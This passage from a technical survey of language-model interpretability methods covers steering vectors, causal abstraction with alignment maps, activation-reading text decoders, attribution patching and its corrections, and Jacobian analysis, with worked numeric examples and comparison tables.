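Using probes to choose the steering direction doesn't fix this. Sarfati and colleagues steered along the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300, and the spread was wrong again. When they instead followed a smooth path through all nine probe vectors, the spread stayed close to 100, but only for means between about 300 and 500. Probe vectors show which directions separate the values, but not where the activations lie.

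The model also makes broad predictions without any editing when the evidence is mixed. When a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predictions quickly centred on the new mean, but they became much broader and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A wide spread therefore doesn't prove that the edited activation is one the model never produces. It does show that the straight-line edit, which was meant to change only the mean, also changed the spread.

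Interpolation fails when two parameters vary together. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for the mean, at a standard deviation of 100, and another for the standard deviation, at a mean of 500. They then tried to predict the activations for other combinations by adding the two shifts:

$$\tilde c(\mu, \sigma) = c(500, 100) + [c(\mu, 100) - c(500, 100)] + [c(500, \sigma) - c(500, 100)]$$

The predicted points did not match the real averages, possibly because the two parameters interact. For example, if one coordinate of the activation held the mean divided by the standard deviation, it would be 5 at the starting point, 6 after raising the mean to 600, and 10 after halving the standard deviation. Adding both shifts to 5 gives 11, but the true value after both changes is 12.

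The method needs many sets of prompts because the shifts don't simply add up. If they did, ten values for each of two parameters would take 19 sets. Instead they take 100, and a third parameter raises the total to 1,000. The researchers also had the advantage of working with numbers. It is much harder to say what the continuous parameters of an ordinary sentence are, let alone vary them one at a time.

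### Why steering vectors are unreliable

A common complaint about steering vectors is that they work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some prompts. Curvature might explain this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* investigates the cause in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector is the mean difference between paired activations with and without the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector.

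The weekday circle shows how a curve could make the differences between training pairs disagree. If the pairs all represent "one day later", the seven differences run once around the circle and end where they started, so they add up to zero. Their mean is therefore also zero and can't work as a steering vector, and collecting more examples won't help.

The thesis concludes that unreliable vectors poorly approximate behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. That is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. The differences would also be inconsistent if a dataset mixed several behaviours under one name, or if its pairs differed in irrelevant ways. A convincing test would fit curves to the behaviours that are hard to steer and check whether moving along those curves steers the model. Sarfati and colleagues did this for number lists, but nobody seems to have done it for a behaviour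 such as sycophancy.

The same thesis compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting steering vectors pointed in different directions, yet they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. A steering vector that works is therefore only one of several directions that can steer the behaviour.

### Aligning a model with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a model implements a whole hypothesized algorithm. If it does, changing an intermediate value inside the model should have the same effect as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm.

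Sutter and colleagues use sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then outputs the other one. To test whether a model does this, a researcher patches part of an activation from one sentence, the source, into another, the base, in which the giver's position differs. At some layer, the researcher

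1. applies an *alignment map* $\phi$, an invertible function that re-expresses both activations in new coordinates;
2. copies the coordinates that are supposed to hold the giver's position from the source into the base;
3. applies $\phi^{-1}$ to get back an ordinary activation, and lets the model finish.

If the algorithm is right, the base sentence should now end in the wrong name, "Kristi". The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that produce the algorithm's answer. Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ to maximize this accuracy.

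Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to rotations, which means that the swap replaces a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a nonlinear map could in principle handle a code like the onion. But Sutter and colleagues proved that with no restriction on $\phi$, any network can be aligned with any algorithm, provided that

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
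- different inputs always give different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation would produce any given output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets the map use each activation as a label for its input and look up what the algorithm would output. The third guarantees that $\phi^{-1}$ can always return an activation that produces that output. The map therefore computes the answer, and the network only converts it into a word.

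These conditions are all plausible. The researchers prove that the second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because the final layer can make some outputs unreachable, but this seems rare in practice.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training will find it, so the researchers tested whether it would, using an invertible neural network as the nonlinear $\phi$. On the mango sentences, the network reached 100% accuracy with untrained language models with random weights, even though these models don't meet the last condition of the theorem. In a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training, although the model only started to solve the task around step 3,000.

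They also trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal. With rotations, the alignment got much worse in the third layer. With the nonlinear map, the layers no longer differed, so the drop with rotations may not show where the network stores the comparison. For one algorithm, alignment stayed at about 50% with every map, and the researchers suspect that even their nonlinear map was too small for it.

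One response is to keep the map linear. On the mango task, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task. This restriction may exclude little for now, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. But the choice assumes an answer to how the model encodes the variable, which is the question at issue. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear result is more trustworthy. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even linear maps may have learned some of the task.

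Another reply is to require the map to generalise. The nonlinear map's accuracy collapsed when the test sentences used names not seen in training, which is good evidence that it had memorised the names. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this, because the map did well on new sentences with familiar names. A useful test set has to hold out something the algorithm treats as interchangeable, such as the names here.

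Limiting the map to linear functions is not enough, because, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows, a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that merely distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. The second controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5), and the same phrase with "woman" gives (1, −0.5). Replacing the man sentence's component along the diagonal with the woman sentence's adds (1, 1), so the result is (0, 0.5) and the verb becomes "are". The experiment seems to show that gender controls whether the verb is plural, which is false in this model.

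Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in two real tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Researchers can guard against this with a control task for alignment, training the same kind of map on a relationship that the model can't plausibly implement, such as gender controlling the verb's number. If accuracy is also high on the control task, high accuracy on the real hypothesis is only weak evidence that the model implements it.

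### Decoders that describe an activation in words

A text decoder is a language model that takes in another model's activation and writes about it in ordinary language. Unlike all the methods so far, it doesn't need a hypothesis to test.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one kind by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The copy's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After an early layer, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own vector $h$, scaled to the same length:

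$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes/no questions about a text (for example, whether a film review is positive), and tasks that involve predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones the activations came from.

Suppose we give an oracle the activation at "is" in the spider prompt and ask which animal the text is about. If it answers "spider", it may have read the concept from the activation, or it may have recovered the words "spins webs" and solved the riddle itself. The second case is called text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Nonlinear probes have the same problem, except that here the probe is an entire language model.

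The best tests therefore use information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used models that others had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, they fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, then gave those models only a name. The oracles stated the right fact about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Untrained copies of the open models did so about 5% of the time. The oracles therefore read something from the activations, but most of their answers are wrong. They also don't flag wrong answers, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

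Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. No one supplies a correct description. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction $\hat h$ is close to the original $h$, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the reward as

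$$r = -2\big(1 - \cos(h, \hat h)\big)$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 scores −0.4. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable when both models started as exact copies of the target model, so they first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation.

This reward does not require the description to be true. A false detail doesn't lower the reward if the reconstructor ignores it, and the two models could come to use an odd phrase as a private code. There is some evidence that a description can help reconstruct or identify an activation without explaining it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear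 probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Researchers have several ways to catch invented descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) first corrects the reconstruction score for chance. It takes the average similarity between reconstructions and *mismatched* activations as a floor and calculates

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

If chance similarity is 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 is only halfway from chance to perfect. The paper also scores the descriptions with a second reconstructor that was not trained with the verbalizer. If the score drops sharply, the verbalizer and its original reconstructor probably relied on a private code. The paper also judges each claim in a description separately, because a description can be right about the topic and still contain an invented name.

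To rule out text inversion, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives identical text to three versions of a model, each fine-tuned to hide a different word. The verbalizer, trained only on the original model, produces a different answer for each version. Since the text is the same, the differences must come from the activations.

The evidence is weaker when the information could be inferred from the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. The descriptions are therefore useful, but the verbalizer that wrote them is also a trained language model and may have made some of the inferences itself.

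None of these checks shows that the model used the information in the description. To test this, a researcher could change "spider" to "ant" in the description, reconstruct an activation from each version, add the difference between the reconstructions to the original activation, and see whether the answer changes from "8" to "6".

### How much flexibility to allow

A sensible rule is to start with a linear method and accept a more flexible one only if it improves the score on the real task more than the score on the control. Suppose a linear probe scores 80% on the real task and 55% on the control, and an MLP scores 90% and 75%. The MLP gained 10 points on the real task but 20 on the control, so the rule favors reporting the linear result. This is only a rule of thumb, since nobody has found a principled way to weigh the two gains against each other. The right control also depends on what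 the method could have done by itself.

| Method | What it could do by itself | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Fit chance patterns in a small dataset | Random labels |
| Linear alignment | Join an unrelated input signal to an output direction | A relationship the model can't plausibly implement |
| Nonlinear probe | Memorise labels, or compute them from other information | Random labels, and rival labels that are equally easy to compute |
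| Fitted curve | Draw a smooth path through unrelated points | Values in shuffled order, values left out of the fit, and properties that should not change |
| Nonlinear alignment | Solve the whole task | A model with random weights, and names or objects absent from training |
| Text decoder | Infer the answer from the text, or invent it | The same text in differently trained models, an independent reconstructor, and a check of each claim |

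A nonlinear alignment has to pass the control for linear alignments as well as its own. Text decoders are an exception to starting with a linear method, because they are most useful when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. If a decoder outputs "spider", the researcher has a specific hypothesis to test with a linear probe and a patch.

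## Scoring the parts of the model for one prompt

Attribution methods use derivatives to estimate, all at once, the effect of patching each part of a model. Researchers then patch only the parts that score highly. The estimates agree almost perfectly with patching for some models and components but are no better than noise for others.

### The procedure

Take the two prompts from the patching example, the webs prompt with the answer "8" and the honey prompt with the answer "6".

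1. Choose a *target*, a single number calculated from the model's output. Here it is the logit for "8" minus the logit for "6".
2. Choose a *baseline*, the activations to compare against. Here they come from the honey prompt.
3. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
4. Run backpropagation from the target on the webs prompt. This one backward pass gives the derivative of the target with respect to every activation.
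5. For each component, subtract the baseline from the activation, multiply each entry of the result by the matching derivative, and add up the products.

Suppose an attention head's output at "is" has only two entries, (3, 1) on the webs prompt and (1, 2) on the honey prompt. If the derivatives are 0.5 and −0.2, the score is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 1.2. Replacing the head's output with the honey version should cut the lead of "8" over "6" by about 1.2.

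### Choosing the output to explain

Suppose an MLP raises the logits of all digits by 2 because the prompt requires a number. Its score is 2 if the target is the logit for "8", and 0 if the target is the logit for "8" minus the logit for "6". Both scores are correct. The single logit helps explain why "8" scored so highly, and the difference helps explain why it scored higher than "6". Subtracting the logit for "eight" from the logit for "8" would instead identify the components that affect whether the model writes a digit or a word.

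The log-probability of "8" is a poor target when the model is confident, because its derivative with respect to the logit for "8" is $1 - p(8)$, which is then close to zero. Suppose "8" and "6" are the only plausible answers and the logit for "8" is higher by 4.6, which gives "8" a probability of 99%. A patch that lowers this lead by 8 makes "6" the more likely answer and reduces the log-probability of "8" by 3.4, but the estimate from the derivative is a drop of only 0.08. The logit difference doesn't have this problem because it leaves out the softmax.

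To explain a longer answer, researchers can use the log-probability of the whole response. This is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one backward pass is still enough. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find which parts of a prompt mattered. But because the sum includes every token, a component can score highly for producing good grammar. To find where the "8" in "It has 8 legs because it is a spider" came from, researchers can use the log-probability of that token alone.

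Sometimes no single token is the right one to explain. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 translate a line of Dante whose translation can begin in many ways, so the logit of any one candidate would explain only an arbitrary choice among them. They instead score each input token by how much it changes the whole predicted distribution. To do this, they find the direction in the final activation along which a small change alters the distribution most, and use the activation's projection onto that direction as the target. They don't use the divergence from the current prediction as the target because it has its minimum at the current input, where its gradient is therefore zero.

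Their other new target is the length of the final activation, which controls how sharply peaked the prediction is, so it can be used to find which inputs make the model confident. When Llama 3.2 continued a chaotic series of numbers, the most influential inputs were earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. In tests that removed tokens from the prompt, these two targets beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The scores have no baseline, so they measure sensitivity to small changes in a token rather than the effect of replacing it with a particular alternative.

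### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a head's output is 5 on the webs prompt and 4 on the honey prompt, and the derivative is 1. The head scores 1 with the honey baseline and 5 with a baseline of zero. The score of 5 includes whatever the head does on both prompts, which the honey baseline and patching from the honey prompt both leave out.

There may be no prompt on which the head outputs zero. If we replace its output with zero, the later layers may receive an activation unlike any they normally process, and we might learn little from the result about how the model works. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts can cause the same problem. *AtP* (2024) therefore defines a component's effect using only activations that the model produces on some real prompt.

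A real prompt can still be a poor baseline. For example, replacing "webs" with a random word might give "the animal that spins Tuesday is", and the scores would partly reflect how the model handles nonsense.

### Attribution patching

Let $M$ be the target, $h$ a component's activation on the webs prompt and $h'$ its baseline. Patching that component changes the target from $M(h)$ to $M(h')$. A Taylor expansion around $h$ gives

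$$M(h') = M(h) + \nabla M(h)\cdot(h'-h) + \tfrac12 (h'-h)^\top H\,(h'-h) + \dots$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching drops everything after the gradient term:

$$M(h) - M(h') \approx \nabla M(h)\cdot(h-h')$$

This is the score from step 5. Neel Nanda named the method, but *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is identical to gradient times input, which other researchers published in 2017.

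Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components the model has. Activation patching needs another forward pass for each component. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so an eleven-token prompt has 11,264 places to patch, not counting MLPs or individual neurons.

The same problem arises for pieces of text. Measuring exactly how deleting each token in a prompt affects the output requires one run of the model per token. Liaw and colleagues warn that a linear approximation can underestimate the effects of deletion. Their method instead combines derivatives along random directions, and the number of runs depends on the accuracy required, not the length of the prompt. This guarantee holds only if the output responds smoothly enough to partial removal of the text. They tested the method on a small retrieval task with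 Llama 3.2 1B.

### When two parts share an effect

A score for a single component can't show how that component interacts with others. Two toy functions illustrate this, both with inputs $a = b = 1$, a baseline of 0 and an output of 1. Removing either input drops the output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ to 0, so both are needed, whereas either input alone is enough to keep the output of $\min(a+b, 1)$ at 1.

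| | ReLU(a + b − 1) | min(a + b, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from patching a alone | 1 | 0 |
| Drop from patching b alone | 1 | 0 |
| Drop from patching both | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient scores at a = b = 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient scores at a = b = 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

At $a = b = 1$ the gradient scores exactly match the effects of patching one input at a time, but they are misleading about the joint effect. For the ReLU they add up to 2, although removing both inputs lowers the output by only 1. For the minimum they are both 0, although the output depends entirely on the two inputs. Patching single components has the same limitation, so approximating it more accurately wouldn't help.

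In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from several model families and found that later components compensated for the loss. The compensation was incomplete on average, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. A head's score on one prompt therefore depends partly on how much the rest of the model compensates for its removal on that prompt.

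As with patching, working in both directions separates the two cases, and here it takes one extra backward pass. If both parts are needed, they score highly on the webs prompt and near zero on the honey prompt. If either part is enough, the pattern reverses. Real components are rarely as clear-cut as the toy examples, so the result is only a hint about which combinations to patch.

### Integrated gradients

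Integrated gradients, also from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

In practice researchers average over a number of steps, often 5 to 30, with a backward pass for each.

Integrated gradients fixes saturation, where the gradient at the input is zero because the output has stopped rising. Take $\min(a, 1)$ at $a = 2$ with a baseline of 0. The gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching gives a score of 0, but replacing $a$ with 0 lowers the output by 1. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the difference of 2 gives the correct score of 1. *SAGE* (2024) recommends integrated gradients for this reason.

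Averaging also helps when the gradient at the starting point is too steep. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. For the edge with the most extreme score, the effect of moving towards the other prompt levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the total effect. Across all the edges tested, attribution scores were about twice as large as the patching effects and explained only 27% of their variance.

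When the line changes several inputs at once, the integrated gradients always add up to the total change in output, which makes them unable to distinguish the toy functions. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ rises only in the second half and $\min(a+b,1)$ only in the first. In both functions, each input has a gradient of 1 for half of the line and 0 for the rest, so all four scores are 0.5, even though no single patch in either function has an effect of 0.5.

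Moving one input at a time removes this ambiguity. When the inputs move from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the ReLU rises by 1 and the minimum doesn't change, so the scores match the results of patching each input alone. But this version needs a full set of steps for every component, which takes more compute than patching. Researchers who use it mostly do so as a standard for judging other gradient methods.

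EAP-IG, from 2024, uses the option that takes less compute to score edges. It moves all the input tokens' vectors together, in steps, from one prompt to the other, averages the gradients over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the activation. Strictly, each step's gradient should be multiplied by that step's change in activation, because activations inside the model don't move in a straight line when the input does. Arora and colleagues call the shortcut mathematically incorrect but found that the two versions usually agree closely.

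### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Attention weights saturate easily because they come from a softmax. Suppose a head at "is" puts 99% of its attention on "webs". The derivative of that weight with respect to its attention score (the number that goes into the softmax) is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If a patch lowers the attention score by 10, a linear estimate from this derivative gives a new weight of 0.89, but the actual weight is 0.004. AtP*, also from 2024, avoids the problem by recomputing the softmax exactly for patched attention scores.

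AtP* also deals with cancellation. Suppose a component adds 10 to the target directly and takes away 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −10 instead of −9, the estimated total is 0 and the component disappears from the ranking. AtP* repeats the backward pass, each time blocking one layer's contribution to the gradient, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. Some of those passes leave out the layer responsible for the cancellation, so the component keeps a noticeable score. On the benchmark tasks that Arora and colleagues used, AtP* took up to 32,000 backward passes, compared with at most 1,000 for attribution patching.

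A different difficulty arises when a head reads the same information from two tokens. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) derives it from the formula for the gradient of an attention score $a_j$. If $s_k$ are the attention weights and $g_k$ is the derivative of the target with respect to $s_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big)$$

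Suppose the head puts 0.49 of its attention on "spins" and 0.49 on "webs", each with $g = 1$, and the remaining 0.02 on a token with $g = 0$. The gradient for "webs" is 0.49 × (1 − 0.98), or about 0.01. This is a fair prediction of the effect of removing attention from "webs" alone, because most of that attention would move to "spins" and the head's contribution would fall only from 0.98 to 0.96. But if the head put no attention on either word, its contribution would fall to 0.

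GIM, the method in this paper, divides the attention scores by 2 during the backward pass, which calculates the gradient as if the softmax were less sharp. In the example, this doubles the score for "webs" to 0.02. GIM is designed to give redundant parts higher scores than patching them one at a time would.

### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation changes the backward pass more thoroughly. It treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, so that credit for the output passes back through the layers without getting lost or counted twice.

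Relevance propagation can help when a layer normalises its input. Suppose the layer divides an activation by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). With the first output as the target and zero as the baseline, gradient times input gives the 3 a score of 0.38 and the 4 a score of −0.38. These cancel because making the whole activation longer doesn't change the output. Relevance propagation treats the length as fixed at 5, which gives scores of 0.6 and 0.

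Patching and relevance propagation give the same result for the 3, since replacing it with 0 lowers the output by 0.6. But replacing the 4 with 0 raises the output from 0.6 to 1. The ordinary gradient predicts this increase well, while relevance propagation does not capture it. Freezing a step makes the scores less noisy by leaving out some real effects.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine these rules with attribution patching. RelP multiplies the activation difference by a propagation coefficient in place of the gradient, and still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Its main rules for a transformer are

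- in normalisation, hold the divisor fixed;
- in activation functions such as GELU, which multiply the input by a factor that depends on it, hold that factor fixed;
- in attention, hold the attention weights fixed;
- where the model multiplies two signals, give each of them half the credit.

The last rule prevents double counting. For $ab$ at $a = b = 1$, gradient times input gives 1 to each factor, although removing both lowers the output by only 1. The rule gives each factor 0.5. As with integrated gradients, the scores add up correctly, but neither equals the effect of patching one factor alone.

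The attention rule has the most serious side effect. Because it holds the attention weights fixed, it gives no credit to a component whose only role is to make the head at "is" attend to "webs" instead of "legs". AttnLRP, a relevance method from 2024, passes half of the credit through the attention weights and half through the information the head copies. To test how much the pathway through the weights matters, Arora and colleagues restored its ordinary gradient in RelP. On a name-completion task in GPT-2, this raised RelP's score on a circuit-finding benchmark from 0.25, which a random ranking would also get, to 1.41.

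### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the ordinary gradient and add back the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$M(h) - M(h') \approx \nabla M(h)\cdot(h-h') - \tfrac12 (h'-h)^\top H\,(h'-h)$$

For the earlier toy logit $a + b^2$ at $b = 3$, the gradient estimate was a drop of 18, but the actual drop is 9. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9, and subtracting it from 18 gives exactly the actual drop.

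The Hessian of a large model is too large to write out, but the formula needs only one product involving it. Backpropagating a second time, through the gradient calculation itself, gives that product. This takes about three times as long as a single backward pass and, unlike attribution patching, requires a separate calculation for each component.

Most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the layers after the component respond to the patch. Correcting only for the curvature of the component's own activation function takes less computation, but Zhang and Wang show that it produces errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it.

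The correction can be wrong when a patch is large, because the curvature may change away from the starting point. For example, the gradient and curvature of $\min(a,1)$ are both zero at $a = 2$, so the correction changes nothing. Zhang and Wang therefore offer a multi-step version that splits the patch into smaller moves and recalculates the gradient and curvature terms for each.

Zhang and Wang also use the correction to flag estimates that may be wrong. The *reliability score* is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. For $a + b^2$ it is 9/18 = 0.5. They suggest treating any estimate with a score above 0.3 as suspect. In Pythia 410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

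One of the heads that the score flagged in GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4, helps detect repeated names. It ranked 7th by its true patching effect, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who looked only at the top 20 heads would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

### How closely the scores match patching

Zhang and Wang's June 2026 comparison is the most useful current one because it measures the size of the errors and covers several models. For each task, they took the five heads with the largest true effects and calculated each method's average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model completes sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right person. In the years task, it completes a date range with a later year. The facts task tests factual recall.

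| Model | Task | Attribution patching | Curvature correction, 1 step | Curvature correction, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 | Years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia 410M | Names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
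| Llama 3.1 8B | Names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – | 21.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | 89.5 |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. On the names task, five correction steps reduce the error to about 3% in three of the four models. On the facts task, every method is off by at least 40%. The facts task used a random word to create the baseline prompt, whereas the names task used a natural swap of names, which may explain part of the gap.

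Five correction steps require as many backward passes as ten steps of integrated gradients, and the two methods perform about equally well. Zhang and Wang ran integrated gradients separately for each head. They estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, so the table has no integrated gradients results for those models.

The errors stay oddly high on some tasks. With enough steps, integrated gradients for a single head should converge on the exact patching effect. In Pythia, however, increasing the steps from 10 to 35 left the error at about 18%, so the remaining error there is probably not due to too few steps.

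GIM does worse than plain attribution patching in every row except GPT-2 on years. This is partly because the table measures how well a method predicts the effect of patching one head, while GIM is designed to credit heads that share an effect. Zhang and Wang say the result doesn't count against using GIM to find circuits, the sets of connected components behind a behaviour.

They left out AtP* and RelP, which score different units. The best evidence on RelP comes from its own paper, which used 100 pairs of name-completion prompts and eight models to measure how well each method's scores correlate with patching. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was large for MLPs and the residual stream, but smaller for attention. Arora and colleagues also found that weak gradient methods disagree with stronger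 ones mainly about MLPs. Attribution patching is therefore a more reasonable choice for attention heads than for whole MLP layers.

These correlations can't be compared directly with the errors in the table. A method whose scores were all exactly double the correct values would have a perfect correlation but large errors. RelP's poor result on the same kind of task in the circuit-finding benchmark is another reason not to rely on correlation alone.

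Results can also differ sharply between similar models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation between its scores and the results of real patching was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. A researcher would need to run some real patching to detect the problem in π0.5, because the scores alone don't show it.

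### Spending a few real patches

Nobody can predict where attribution patching will fail, so researchers need to run some exact patches anyway. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also uses them to correct the other scores. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's score tended to be wrong in the same direction on different prompts. A few exact measurements can therefore show which components' scores are wrong and by how much, and the correction carries over to new prompts. It should work best on prompts of the same kind as those measured, because a component's error depends on how the later layers respond.

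Patching single components exactly can still miss components with shared effects. If "spins" and "webs" each let the model identify the spider, the components that read them may all score near zero on the webs prompt and never reach the shortlist. The researcher can include them by adding the components that score highly on the honey prompt, and then patch pairs from the shortlist. Twenty components make 190 pairs, which is manageable, whereas testing every combination would take about a million runs.

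## Using the whole Jacobian of one prompt

The gradient of one logit describes how small changes to the input would move that logit. The full Jacobian does the same for every entry of the final activation, so a researcher can look for the most influential changes without first choosing an output to explain. Computing it takes one backward pass per row, or 3,072 for Llama 3.2 3B.

### Singular vectors

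Nobody can read a matrix with millions of entries directly. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

$$J = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each right singular vector $v_i$ is a direction in which the input could change, and the left singular vector $u_i$ is the direction in which the output then moves. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the length of the output change divided by the length of the input change.

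The toy model with logits $ab$ and $a + b^2$ had the Jacobian $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$ at $(2, 3)$. Its singular values are 6.65 and 2.41. For the larger one, $v$ is (0.33, 0.94) and $u$ is (0.43, 0.90). The most influential small change is therefore mostly an increase in $b$, and it raises the second logit about twice as fast as the first.

The *stable rank* measures how many directions account for most of the effect. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, here 50/44.2, or 1.13. Other directions can still matter when the stable rank is near 1. For example, one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.5 give a stable rank of only 1.25.

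### The detached Jacobian

A Jacobian describes how a network's output changes with its input, but in some networks, multiplying the Jacobian by the input also reproduces the output exactly. Arcadia Science (2025) describes early work on one such kind, networks that have only ReLU activations and linear layers without constant terms. For example, ReLU(2x) has slope 2 at $x = 3$, and multiplying 2 by 3 gives the output, 6. These networks are piecewise linear, so the same Jacobian usually works for nearby inputs too.

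Transformers don't have this property. In a normalisation layer, for example, the Jacobian multiplied by the input gives zero, whatever the output is. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, restores the property by writing each nonlinear step as $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input, and treating $A(x)$ as a constant when taking derivatives. The constants are much the same as in RelP: the divisor in normalisation, the attention weights, and the gate in the MLP (the nonlinear factor that multiplies another signal). Everything that remains is linear, including the vectors that attention copies between positions. The whole model then reduces to one matrix per input token:

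$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i$$

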